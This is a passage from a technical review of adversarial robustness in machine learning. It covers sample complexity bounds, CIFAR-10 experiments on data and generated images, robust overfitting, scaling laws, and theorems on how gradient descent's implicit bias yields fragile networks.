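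The proof depends on the fixed points *zᵢ*. A single RERM classifier can have a separate weak point near each new input, chosen from infinitely many, and the VC dimension does not limit how many inputs it is vulnerable on. An attacker can defeat the vote only by finding one point where many classifiers are wrong together, and the VC dimension limits how often that happens.

### How many training runs the vote needs

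Running RERM on 2ᵐ subsets is impossible in practice. A random selection of subsets is enough if the vote of the resulting predictors is close to the full vote at every input at once. This takes a number of runs proportional to the dual VC dimension *v*\*, plus a term for the desired confidence. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, unlike those in the 2019 boosting method.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* also proves that fewer than *v*\* RERM runs can be too few. For every *v* and every sample size, it constructs classes with *v*\* = 2^(*v*+1) − 1 for which any learner that makes fewer than *v*\* runs can have an error under attack that exceeds 20% with probability at least a third. The threshold is 2,047 runs when *v* = 10 and more than two million when *v* = 20.

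The proof uses a very large collection of classifiers and inputs of the form (*b*, *J*), where *b* is a label and *J* is a list of at most 2ᵛ − 1 classifiers. Classifiers on the list output the opposite of *b*, and all others output *b*. With fewer than *v*\* runs, the learner sees at most 2(2ᵛ − 1) classifiers, which can be divided into two lists *J*₁ and *J*₂ of permitted length. The classifiers in *J*₁ output − on both (+, *J*₁) and (−, *J*₂), and those in *J*₂ output + on both. So no classifier the learner has seen distinguishes the two inputs, although their correct labels are + and − respectively. A random relabelling of the inputs hides which is which, and the attacker can use whichever one suits the true label. More training examples do not help, because the collection is so large that many classifiers still fit the sample and RERM need not return the right one.

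This limit applies to learners that can explore *H* only by running RERM. A learner with other information about *H* might need fewer runs. Classes whose dual VC dimension *v*\* is exponential in *v* are also unusual. For feed-forward networks with threshold units, for example, *v*\* is at most polynomial in *v*.

### Why robustness can cost nothing extra and still cost more

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning when both learn the same class *H* and each is measured on its most difficult distribution. This is consistent with the Gaussian, linear and hypercube results, which compare the two on distributions where ordinary learning is easy.

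| Family | Examples for accuracy | Examples for robustness | VC dimension of a class with the robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes, *d* = 100 million, σ = 50, *r* = 0.25, error 1% | 1 | more than 4, at most about 117 | 100 million |
| Linearly separated, no room to spare, error ε | order of 1/ε | at least of order *d*/ε | *d* + 1 |
| Hypercube, *d* = 23, error 10% | 0 | about 6.75 million | 4,194,304 |

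For the Gaussian classes, the relevant hypothesis class contains the linear classifiers without a constant term, whose VC dimension is *d*. Ordinary learning of this hypothesis class takes a number of examples proportional to *d* on the hardest distribution. One example suffices for the Gaussian classes only because thousands of coordinates each give weak evidence for the same label. Robust learning takes more than one example but still far fewer than *d*, so it stays well within the general bound. In the separated linear case, ordinary learning needs few examples because the gap between the classes is wide. An attacker who uses up the gap removes this advantage, and robust learning then needs as many examples as linear learning does in general.

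In the hypercube family, a learner that needs only accuracy can use a class with a single member, the sign of the last coordinate, whose VC dimension is zero. The attack makes that class useless, so robustness requires a different one, which includes a classifier for every possible rule φ. Together these classifiers can label the 2²² corners in every possible way, so their VC dimension is 2²², and the general bound also calls for millions of examples. Learning the larger class would take just as many examples without an attacker if the last coordinate did not reveal the label.

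Whether a shortage of examples explains the fragility of neural networks therefore depends on how complicated the robust rule for photographs is compared with the fragile cues that also predict the label. The VC bounds cannot settle this, because they guarantee nothing at CIFAR-10's sample size, even for ordinary accuracy. Large networks can fit almost any labelling of the 50,000 training images, so their VC dimension is at least about 50,000. Yet networks reach high ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, so real images are far from the most difficult distribution.

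The 2026 theorems suggest an experiment because adversarial training is an approximate form of RERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether a vote over networks trained on different subsets of the training data improves robust accuracy on new images. If it did so without additional training images, part of the current gap between training and test accuracy under attack would be due to the algorithm. Their theorem does not guarantee an improvement, because it assumes that every run of RERM finds the best classifier in its class. That can take an infeasible amount of computation, and under standard cryptographic assumptions there are robust classifiers that no efficient learner can find, even when the data are sufficient to identify them.

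## Too few samples: what trained networks show

No theorem gives the number of photographs a robust network needs, but one can train networks on samples of different sizes and compare the results. Prach and Lampert did this with subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. When they divided the number of images by *k*, they multiplied the number of passes through the data by *k*, so every network was trained with the same amount of computation. They measured certified accuracy for perturbations of Euclidean length 36/255, using networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

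On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points, and training on all 50,000 images gave 62%. Results on the three datasets fit a single S-shaped pattern. With very few training images, the networks do little better than chance. Certified accuracy then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size, and on MNIST it levels off as it nears 100%.

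Prach and Lampert suggest why the middle of the curve follows a logarithm. Suppose that the answer on a test image depends only on its nearest training image. The *n*th training image has a chance of about 1/*n* of being the nearest so far, so doubling the sample from *n* to 2*n* replaces the nearest image about

$$\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\frac1i\approx\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

times on average, whatever *n* is. Equal gains per doubling would follow if each replacement helped equally. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images they also estimate that the data behave as if they had about 28 dimensions. Halving the distance to the nearest training image would then take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images. Nearest neighbours would eventually be robust on such data, but nobody could collect enough of it.

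The CIFAR-10 curve is still rising at 50,000 images, so these networks very probably have a positive sample shortfall. Its size is much less certain, because the curve must flatten somewhere. Prach and Lampert cite a certified accuracy of 78.1% for the best network of this kind, which was trained on a million additional generated images. A gain of five points for every doubling of the training set would have given about 84%.

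### Computation, capacity and architecture

Prach and Lampert checked several other reasons why a network trained on more data might do better. With the number of images fixed, more passes through the data also raised certified accuracy, but by much less than adding images did, and the gains leveled off.

The networks are also large enough to fit their training data. After 3,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images, without the usual random cropping and flipping, they fitted those images almost perfectly with certified robustness. One network achieved this even for perturbations of length 1, about seven times the usual limit. Accuracy on the test images was far lower at every perturbation size. Prach and Lampert point out that a network able to fit 50,000 images robustly may still be too small to fit the whole distribution.

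To test whether layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 themselves prevent a network from generalising, Prach and Lampert built one architecture and changed only a parameter of the loss. One setting gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy, while another gave 76.8% and 61.7%. The architecture therefore allows good ordinary generalisation, although no setting did well on both measures. They also found that convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, did hardly better than networks without that structure once both had trained for long enough. It is surprising that convolution reduces the need for data so little here, since it helps a great deal with ordinary accuracy.

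### Fragile cues in CIFAR-10

In the hypercube family, accuracy is easy and robustness needs an enormous number of samples because a tiny coordinate reveals the label. Prach and Lampert looked for something similar in photographs. They computed the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some of the 3,072 components from every image and trained two networks on what was left, a standard one for ordinary accuracy and a 1-Lipschitz one for certified accuracy.

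| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary accuracy, test | Certified accuracy, training | Certified accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold 2% of the variance, yet a standard network reaches 85% accuracy from them alone. A small perturbation can overwrite such slight differences, so the robust network does no better than chance, even on its training images. Removing only the middle components, 17 to 512, makes the data most like the hypercube. Ordinary accuracy stays at 86%, while the robust network gets 65% of the training images right but only 35% of the test images.

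In the hypercube family, a perfectly robust rule exists by construction and only the shortage of examples keeps a learner from finding it, but nobody knows whether such a rule exists for photographs without their middle components. The first 16 components may not determine what a picture shows, since a standard network reaches only 43% accuracy from them. In that case, the low robust accuracy on the truncated images is partly a distribution shortfall. The experiment does establish that CIFAR-10 contains fragile cues that are enough for high accuracy, so ordinary training can succeed without learning a robust rule.

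### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training has another problem with small samples, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In ordinary training, researchers usually continue for as long as they can, since this seldom reduces accuracy on new images. In adversarial training, the error on attacked training images keeps falling, but the error on attacked test images eventually starts to rise. On CIFAR-10, the test error is lowest shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps).

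| Dataset and maximum change | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and stopped when the error on them was lowest. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, this gave a test error under attack of 46.9%, against 46.7% when the test images were used to choose the best stopping point. Early stopping alone also matched the gains reported for several newer training methods. One of these, TRADES, adds a term to the loss to balance errors on unaltered and attacked images. Its published error was 43.4%, and the original method with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture under the same attack.

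In Section 2's accounting, the 8.2 points lost on CIFAR-10 count as sample shortfall for the algorithm "train to the end", because with unlimited data every step could use new images and no gap between training and test error could open. But stopping early recovers all 8.2 points without any new images. So one algorithm can have a large sample shortfall that a slightly different algorithm would not have, and a gap between training and test accuracy does not prove that more data is the only cure.

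Early stopping does not remove the need for data, though. Rice and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, masking out patches of the images and blending pairs of images, but none of these improved significantly on early stopping. Only adding half a million photographs did, lowering the smaller network's error to 40.2% when combined with early stopping. Wider networks also had lower errors, but they overfitted too.

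### Bias and variance in adversarial training

The 2018 scheme was inspired by bias and variance. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured both directly in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They split the training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They calculated the variance from how much the networks' outputs differed on the same test image, and the bias as the rest of the squared error. They did this on CIFAR-10 for training perturbations from 0 to 20/255, mostly measuring the error on unaltered images.

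The bias grew steadily with the size of the perturbation and was always the larger part of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the perturbation size at which the network could no longer fit all the attacked training images. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet.

Adversarial training is often pictured in two dimensions, with a jagged boundary winding between small boxes around the data points. When Yu and colleagues trained networks on such data, the variance only rose in two dimensions, but in 20 dimensions it rose and then fell, as it does for photographs.

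The large bias may be partly due to too few samples, even though small samples are usually associated with variance, so it doesn't show that the distribution or the algorithm is at fault. The bias here is the error of the average network trained on 25,000 images, and more data can improve that average. Yu and colleagues found that additional unlabelled photographs lowered both the bias and the variance. The variance can also have causes other than a small sample, since one-nearest-neighbour on noisy labels keeps a positive variance however large the sample becomes. Because the bias can include parts of all three shortfalls, the measurements are mainly useful for comparing remedies. Early stopping lowers the variance and slightly raises the bias, while starting from a network already adversarially trained on other data mainly lowers the bias.

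### Unlabelled and generated images

The additional photographs in these experiments came without labels. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used an ordinary classifier to label half a million of them and then ran adversarial training on the enlarged set. Most of these labels are right, because ordinary classifiers are accurate on unaltered images. 50,000 images are enough to train such a classifier, which can then label the additional images that adversarial training needs.

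Later work replaced the photographs with generated images. Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used 100 million of them. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used up to 50 million from a newer diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. RobustBench includes five CIFAR-10 entries with one large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, that differ in their additional data:

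| Additional training images | Year | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| Photographs | 2020 | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a newer generator | 2023 | 70.69% |

The two entries from 2020 come from the same paper, so the difference of almost 9 points between them is the best evidence in the table for the effect of data. The later entries also differ in other parts of the training, but comparing 2021 with 2023 still suggests that the quality of generated images matters at least as much as their number.

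### What a generator can add

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that the 2023 method builds its generator using no real images beyond the original training set. The 50 million generated images therefore contain no observations that the 50,000 photographs lacked. A generator that only reproduced those photographs would add nothing, so the gain has to come from the new images it makes. These depend on assumptions about how images vary, which are built into the generator's architecture and training.

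Whether such a gain counts as "more data" depends on what is included in the algorithm. Adversarial training by itself receives a sample a thousand times larger. But the full procedure, which trains a generator, produces images and then trains a classifier on them, still starts from 50,000 photographs. By the definitions used here, it is a different algorithm with the same *n*, so the increase from 57.14% to 70.69% is an improvement in the algorithm. The original photographs were already enough for a robust accuracy of about 70%, so a shortage of photographs was not what limited the earlier result to 57%.

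Huang and colleagues offer further evidence that the generator does more than supply images. During adversarial training, they added a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features on an attacked image towards the features that the frozen generator computes. On CIFAR-10, this generator had also produced the additional images. The added term consistently improved robust accuracy in experiments with 1 million, 20 million and 50 million generated images. The generator's features are already somewhat robust. A simple classifier trained on them withstood small perturbations better than a standard network did, though it fell well short of an adversarially trained one.

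Some generated datasets contain information from outside the original training set. For the certified accuracy of 78.1% mentioned above, the researchers filtered their generated images with a model trained on 940 million images. Some of that gain may therefore come from real photographs outside CIFAR-10, which would make it an effect of more real data.

### Scaling laws and the current record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the amount of data, the size of the network and the quality of the images together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, nearly always using each image once. Seven generators produced images of different quality, which they measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real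 images. In its simplest form, for perfect images, their law for the loss under attack is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{a}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{M^{\beta}}+e,$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *M* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while *e* remains. With poorer images, both *b* and *e* are larger, so an unlimited supply from an imperfect generator leads to a worse limit.

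The law implies that, with good images, network and dataset should grow at about the same rate. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder's, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run then reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. It used 500 million training samples, with seven drawn from a pool of 300 million generated images for every one drawn from the CIFAR-10 photographs.

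That result still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. *MeanSparse* (2024) briefly seemed to do better, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered the figure to 73.10%. The method adds an operation to the trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals, and it needs no new data. On CIFAR-100, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%, achieved by the 2023 method with 50 million generated images.

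Bartoldson and colleagues also extended their law to unlimited data, unlimited network size and perfect images, where projected robust accuracy levels off near 90%. This estimates the limit *L* for a definite rule of growth, which is needed for a neural network's algorithm shortfall. Taken at face value, the projection attributes about 16 points to finite data and finite networks, and about 10 points to the distribution and algorithm shortfalls together. The law cannot separate these two shortfalls, because every network in the study had the same basic architecture and training method. The projection also extends far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that reaching about 90% would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their record run.

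### Attacked images that people mislabel

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the remaining 10% comes from the attacks. A perturbation of 8/255 might sometimes change a picture of a horse so much that it no longer looks like a horse, and the original label would then be wrong. They asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people agreed on a class other than the original label.

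If people also correctly labeled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, very close to the projected ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The study is small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The two figures near 90% measure different things, so their agreement may be a coincidence. AutoAttack generated the perturbations to fool a network, and perturbations designed to fool people might lower the human figure.

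An image that fools people also does not have to fool every classifier, because even the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes that Yang and colleagues found are far enough apart for a classifier to label both correctly under attack. The invalid images therefore show that 8/255 is sometimes too large a limit for the benchmark's purpose, but they do not prove that *A*\* is 0.9.

### Scale without adversarial training, and language models

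The largest vision models learn from far more images than any of these networks, mostly without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. In separate analyses of each factor, the attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters.

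These figures are weak evidence about small perturbations, because the attacks covered images with visible geometric masks, changed their style or blurred them, with no limit on the size of the change. The models also differed in architecture and training method, and those with more data tended to be larger, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected collections did better than others trained on much larger ones.

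Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared language models more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They adapted models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters to tasks such as recognising spam, then attacked them by adding a short string of text to the input. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a 12-billion-parameter model. But on spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool.

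Adversarial training helped models of every size, and larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness, although they needed more computation. Model size and sample size are therefore partly interchangeable here, as they are in the scaling law for images. But Howe and colleagues did not vary the amount of text the models first learned from, so their results don't show whether more of it would make a language model robust. The text the attacker adds is also not a small perturbation in the sense of a distance *r*. After training against strings at the end of the input, the larger models also resisted strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

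## The learning algorithm as a cause: training, computation and model size

The experiments with more images and larger networks mostly kept the training method fixed. That method can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists and the sample is large enough to identify it. Training may produce a different classifier that fits the data equally well. Finding the robust one may also take more computation than is feasible, or the model may have too few parameters to represent it.

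RERM could fail because it could return any classifier that fit the training data. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, is more predictable, and theorists have worked out which classifier it finds in some simple cases.

### Which network gradient descent finds

Most of the theorems concern two-layer ReLU networks, which compute a score

$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\max\{0,\;\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j\}$$

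and give the label + or − according to its sign. Each term is one neuron, which is active where the expression after the comma is positive, and θ stands for all the parameters together. With enough neurons, a great many settings of θ label every training example correctly. Gradient descent repeatedly changes θ a little in the direction that lowers the training loss, and it ends at some of these settings rather than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because the loss does not ask for it. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) proposes that the fragility of trained networks is one of its consequences.

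For the usual classification losses, the end point is partly known. Once every training example has the right label, making all the parameters larger always lowers the loss further, so they grow without limit and only their proportions settle down. With very small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, these proportions approach a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

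Training searches for the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum.

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the training inputs, so a bias toward small weights helps robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that small parameters and robustness can conflict in two-layer networks.

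### An example with a hundred clusters

Suppose the data form 100 very tight clusters, each centred at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. Fifty clusters are labelled + and fifty are labelled −. Any two centres are √2 apart, so a classifier can withstand perturbations of Euclidean length up to half that distance, about 0.707.

One network that fits the data has a single neuron for each class, which adds up the coordinates belonging to that class:

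$$F(x)=\max\Big\{0,\sum_{j\in +}x_j\Big\}-\max\Big\{0,\sum_{j\in -}x_j\Big\}.$$

At the centre of a + cluster, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. An attacker can lower all fifty + coordinates by 0.01 and raise all fifty − coordinates by 0.01. Both sums are then ½ and the score is zero, although the perturbation is only √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1 long.

Another network has one neuron for each cluster, max{0, 2*xⱼ* − 1}, which is active only when *xⱼ* exceeds ½. A perturbation shorter than ½ can neither switch off the correct cluster's neuron nor switch on any other, so the label stays the same.

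To see which network has the smaller parameters, note that we can shift scale between the two layers of a neuron without changing its output. The smallest possible sum of squares for a neuron is 2|*v*| times the length of its inner weights and bias together. This gives the following totals, with a third network for comparison:

| Network | Sum of squared parameters | Shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero |
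|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, each adding up one class | 28 | 0.10 |
| 100 neurons max{0, *xⱼ*} | 200 | 0.14 |
| 100 neurons max{0, 2*xⱼ* − 1} | 447 | 0.50 |

The least robust network has by far the smallest parameters. Adding biases to its two neurons lowers the total to about 20, and a perturbation of length 0.1 still fools it. With *k* clusters, half with each label, a perturbation of length 1/√*k* fools the two-neuron network, while the thresholded network withstands any perturbation shorter than ½ for every *k*.

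### The theorems and their assumptions

Vardi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for *m* training inputs in *d* dimensions, each of length √*d* and nearly perpendicular to the others, with a fixed share of each label. At every stationary point of the problem above, a perturbation of length on the order of √(*d*/*m*) changes the label the network assigns to every training example. Another two-layer network, with one neuron per example, withstands perturbations of length on the order of √*d*. If *m* is proportional to *d* and the inner products between inputs stay bounded, the perturbation that changes the labels has a length that stays bounded as *d* grows.

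The damaging perturbation is the same vector for all the examples, apart from its sign, and it depends only on the training set. It therefore fools every two-layer network that gradient flow might converge to, whatever the network's width or starting point. In real networks, too, one perturbation can often fool a network on many images, and many networks on the same image.

The theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than dimensions, and it covers only attacks on the training examples. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with larger samples, using up to *d*^1.5 examples in *d* dimensions, for *d* from 100 to 1,000 (about 31,600 examples at *d* = 1,000). A single perturbation much shorter than √*d* still changed the predicted label of at least 92% of the training examples. Making the network 80 times as wide had almost no effect. However, they had assigned the labels at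 random, so the networks had no rule to learn and could only memorise the labels.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks on new inputs when the labels follow a rule. The inputs come from *k* Gaussian clusters with centres of length √*d*, and inputs in the same cluster share a label. About *k* ln² *d* training examples are enough for the trained network to label nearly all new inputs correctly. Yet a perturbation on the order of √(*d*/*k*) changes the network's label for nearly all of them, while another two-layer network can withstand perturbations of size √*d*/8.

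Neither the distribution nor the sample explains this failure. Frei and colleagues point out that if the clusters are tight, the one-nearest-neighbour rule trained on the same examples withstands perturbations on the order of √*d*. A very simple algorithm therefore finds a robust classifier that gradient flow does not find. Adding any realistic amount of data would not help, because the theorem holds even for samples larger than any power of *d*. The theorem does not cover unlimited data, because a large enough sample would contain stray points with conflicting labels.

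The assumptions are demanding. The centres must be nearly perpendicular, and if σ is the standard deviation of the clusters in each direction and *M* the largest inner product between two centres, then

$$k\big(M+4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1\big)\;\le\;\frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d+1}{10}.$$

Even with exactly perpendicular centres and σ = 1/√*d*, the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image allow only nine clusters, and the difference between √(*d*/*k*) and √*d* matters little when *k* is that small. A hundred clusters need about 44,000 dimensions at this σ and more than eight billion at σ = 1. These limits probably come from the method of proof, since experiments well outside them show the same behaviour.

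### How neurons come to learn averages

The proofs of Vardi and Frei and their colleagues describe the end of training without following the route there. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, looked at the beginning. When the starting parameters are tiny, the neurons first turn towards certain directions and only later grow in size. A neuron that votes for + turns towards a weighted sum of the cluster centres *xₖ* on which it is active,

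$$\sum_{k} y_k\,x_k\;p\,\cos^{p-1}(x_k,w),$$

where *p* = 1 for an ordinary ReLU. All the active centres then have equal weight. The neuron is drawn towards the average of its class, which is the fragile solution in the example.

Min and Vidal's remedy is to replace the ReLU with a polynomial version, max{0, ⟨*w*, *x*⟩}ᵖ/‖*w*‖ᵖ⁻¹. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ReLU's output by the cosine of the angle between *w* and *x*, raised to the power *p* − 1, so a neuron responds less to inputs that point in other directions. Suppose a neuron's cosines with two + centres are 0.8 and 0.6. With *p* = 1, both centres pull equally, and the neuron moves to the direction halfway between them. With *p* = 2, the pull is exactly along the neuron's present direction, so the method needs a higher power. With *p* = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, which gives a direction with cosines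 of 0.87 and 0.49, so the neuron turns towards the centre it was already closer to.

In the example with 100 clusters, the resulting network adds the cubes of the positive + coordinates and subtracts those of the − coordinates. Raising fifty − coordinates by 0.01 each now changes the score by only 0.00005. The smallest successful attack lowers the correct coordinate to ½ and raises a single wrong one to ½. This takes a perturbation of 0.707, and no classifier can force an attacker to use a larger one.

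In 2024, Min and Vidal conjectured that training reaches these two kinds of network, and two later papers proved it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent on a ReLU network brings every neuron's weights close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. The trained network is nearly perfectly accurate without an attack, but its astuteness at a radius on the order of √(*d*/*k*) is nearly zero. The proof requires *d* to be at least on the order of *k*¹⁰, but the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

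Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that for tight clusters and any *p* above 2, gradient flow without adversarial training reaches a network that withstands perturbations close to √2/2. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with *p* = 3 came close to this limit. Two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a network with another common activation function, and a linear classifier were all much less robust.

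The 2025 proof assumes conditions far from ordinary practice. The training loss is the squared error, and the sample has equally many examples from every cluster. The starting parameters must be on the order of α^(8*K*), where *K* is the number of clusters and α measures their width. For α = 0.1 and 20 clusters, that is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Every cluster must also start with a neuron clearly closer to it than to the other clusters of its class, which random parameters in high dimension do not provide. Even so, Min and Vidal found that training from random parameters reached the robust classifier.

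### More detailed labels, and tests on images

Averaging discards the clusters because the training labels do not identify them. Li and colleagues proved that a network trained to predict each input's cluster learns one centre per neuron. Using these predictions only to choose between + and − gives a classifier that withstands perturbations on the order of √*d*. The cluster labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, since Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is still fragile. Here the implicit bias of gradient descent helps by leading training away from that network.

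They tried the idea on images by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, and the MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained with all ten labels and then used for the two-way decision were more robust at larger perturbations than networks trained with two labels. Min and Vidal also tested their activation function on odd and even digits, and on photographs of 256 kinds of object, which they sorted into ten arbitrary groups. In both cases, a higher *p* made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate on unaltered inputs. It also helped on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the classes have no known subclasses. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory may not explain the gain.

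These experiments merge classes artificially. Such merging cannot be the main reason networks are fragile on the standard benchmark, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench learns from all ten labels and still has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. But a class such as "dog" may contain many subclasses that the labels do not distinguish. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine many local, robust features into one fragile feature, in a more complicated way than averaging. Nobody has shown that the subclasses of photographs are nearly perpendicular, as the theorems require.

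### Slow progress towards a robust network

Even where the implicit bias favours robustness, training may end before the classifier becomes robust. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies perhaps the smallest possible case, in which a network with two ReLU neurons is trained on two inputs, −1 with the label − and +1 with the label +. The most robust classifier changes its prediction at 0, and gradient descent converges to it.

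After some time, each neuron is active on only one of the two inputs. The network then switches labels at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

The numerator settles at a constant *c* that depends on the starting parameters. The denominator grows only logarithmically with the number of steps *t*, because the gradients shrink as the examples become easier. With step size η, the switch is therefore at about *c*/ln(η*t*), and halving its distance from 0 requires squaring η*t*. If *c* = 1 and η = 0.01, the switch is at about 0.11 after a million steps and at 0.054 after ten billion.

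Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to be no faster. In this example the delay matters little, since after a million steps the classifier withstands perturbations up to 89% of the best achievable size. The delay matters more when the starting parameters are badly unbalanced, which makes *c* large.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the loss, which changes the classifier that training converges to. For a linear classifier and attacks that limit the maximum change, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the attacked loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin under attack. The proof covers large steps, whereas a 2020 proof required steps no larger than the order of e^(−√*d*), up to a constant in the exponent, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions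 and a constant of 1, that limit is about 10⁻²⁴. No comparable theorem covers deep networks trained this way.

### Networks before training

Networks start training with random parameters, and they already have adversarial examples at that point. Several groups have proved that in a random fully connected network, some small perturbation changes the sign of the score at almost any given input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* extends this result to convolutional networks, with a short proof based on rotations.

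The proof is simplest for activation functions that satisfy σ(−*z*) = −σ(*z*). A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input does not change the probabilities of the network's outputs. In an even number of dimensions, −*x* is one of the rotated versions of *x*, and its score is the opposite of that of *x*. Half of all rotated versions therefore have a positive score and half a negative one, and by concentration of measure most of them lie close to a version with the other sign. For a fully connected network with *d* inputs, the probability that a perturbation of relative length τ/√(*d* − 2) is enough is at least

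$$1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}.$$

For 3,072 inputs and a probability of 99%, τ is 13 and the relative length is 23%. A grey image with every value at ½ has a length of 27.7, so the guaranteed perturbation can be as long as 6.5, which is 13 times RobustBench's Euclidean limit. In the convolutional version, *d* is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only three, and for so few the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore shows a trend in high dimensions but does not explain the attacks on CIFAR-10.

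Vardi and colleagues object that trained networks are not random, so a property of random networks may disappear in training. But some of the initial randomness can survive. In a two-layer network, every gradient step changes a neuron's inner weights by a combination of training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a subspace, the parts of the weights perpendicular to it keep their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit by moving an input out of the subspace. Consistent with this, Min and Vidal (2025) found that their method needs small initial weights to produce a robust network.

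In CIFAR-10, principal components 513 to 3,072 together hold only 2% of the variance. Although photographs don't lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, training may therefore leave the weights along many directions close to their initial values. If so, part of a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from its random initialization, and ordinary training doesn't remove this part because it hardly affects the training loss.

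### Robust rules that take too long to find

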